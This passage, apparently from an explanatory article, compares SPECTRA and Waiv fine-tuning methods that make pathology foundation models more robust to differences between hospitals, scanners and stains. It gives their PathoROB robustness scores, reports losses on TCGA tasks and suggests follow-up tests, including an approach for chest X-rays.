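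SPECTRA also avoids the problem that makes adversarial training fail, because it is not designed to remove the difference between two hospitals' patients. Each pair of images shows the same tissue under two conditions, so the disease is the same in both, apart from small differences between neighbouring slices.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, by researchers at the company Waiv, reports similar improvements with its own procedure. The SPECTRA paper points out that Waiv has not described its training objective or data, so nobody else can reproduce its work. Both teams measured PathoROB's robustness index, averaged over three datasets. Five of the models appear in both studies:

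| Model | SPECTRA: before | SPECTRA: after | Waiv: before | Waiv: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.811 | 0.917 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.858 | 0.918 |

Across all ten models that Waiv tested, the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On the Camelyon dataset, whose five medical centres contributed no data to the fine-tuning, the index for Phikon-v2 rose from 0.019 to 0.702. Before fine-tuning, its embeddings grouped partly by centre and not by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, they grouped largely by the presence of cancer and almost not at all by centre.

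SPECTRA's training also used no images from the PathoROB centres, but its developers used the index to decide when to stop training, so they describe these gains as optimistic. A cleaner test used stains and scanners held out of training. The models' accuracy at finding the matching patch among 256 candidates rose from 75–98% to over 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains.

These improvements on new sources concern which images a model treats as similar. SPECTRA's developers say they did not measure diagnostic accuracy, but they trained simple classifiers on the embeddings for 38 whole-slide tasks, and the average AUC rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038. On PathoROB's three datasets, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier hardly changed. Waiv's ten models also improved on average on 63 slide tasks, though a few did slightly worse on other benchmarks.

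SPECTRA's clearest losses were on tasks from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with slides from more than 140 institutions. On one TCGA classification dataset, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points. TCGA's institutions supplied different cancers, so recognising the institution can help a model identify the cancer. The developers can't tell whether the models did worse because they lost this shortcut or because fine-tuning removed useful information about the tissue. Predicted probabilities also became less reliable for four of the seven models.

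Researchers could separate the two explanations by training classifiers on TCGA with the original and fine-tuned embeddings, then testing both on the same cancer types from institutions outside the archive. If the fine-tuned version did better there, it probably scored lower on TCGA because it had lost a shortcut. If it did worse there too, fine-tuning probably removed information about the cancer.

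Chest X-rays have no equivalent training set because X-raying a patient on seven machines, unlike scanning a slide seven times, would mean extra radiation. Researchers could instead process the same raw detector data with several manufacturers' software and train a model to match the results. This would cover differences in contrast and sharpness, but not in the patient's position or the choice of a portable machine.
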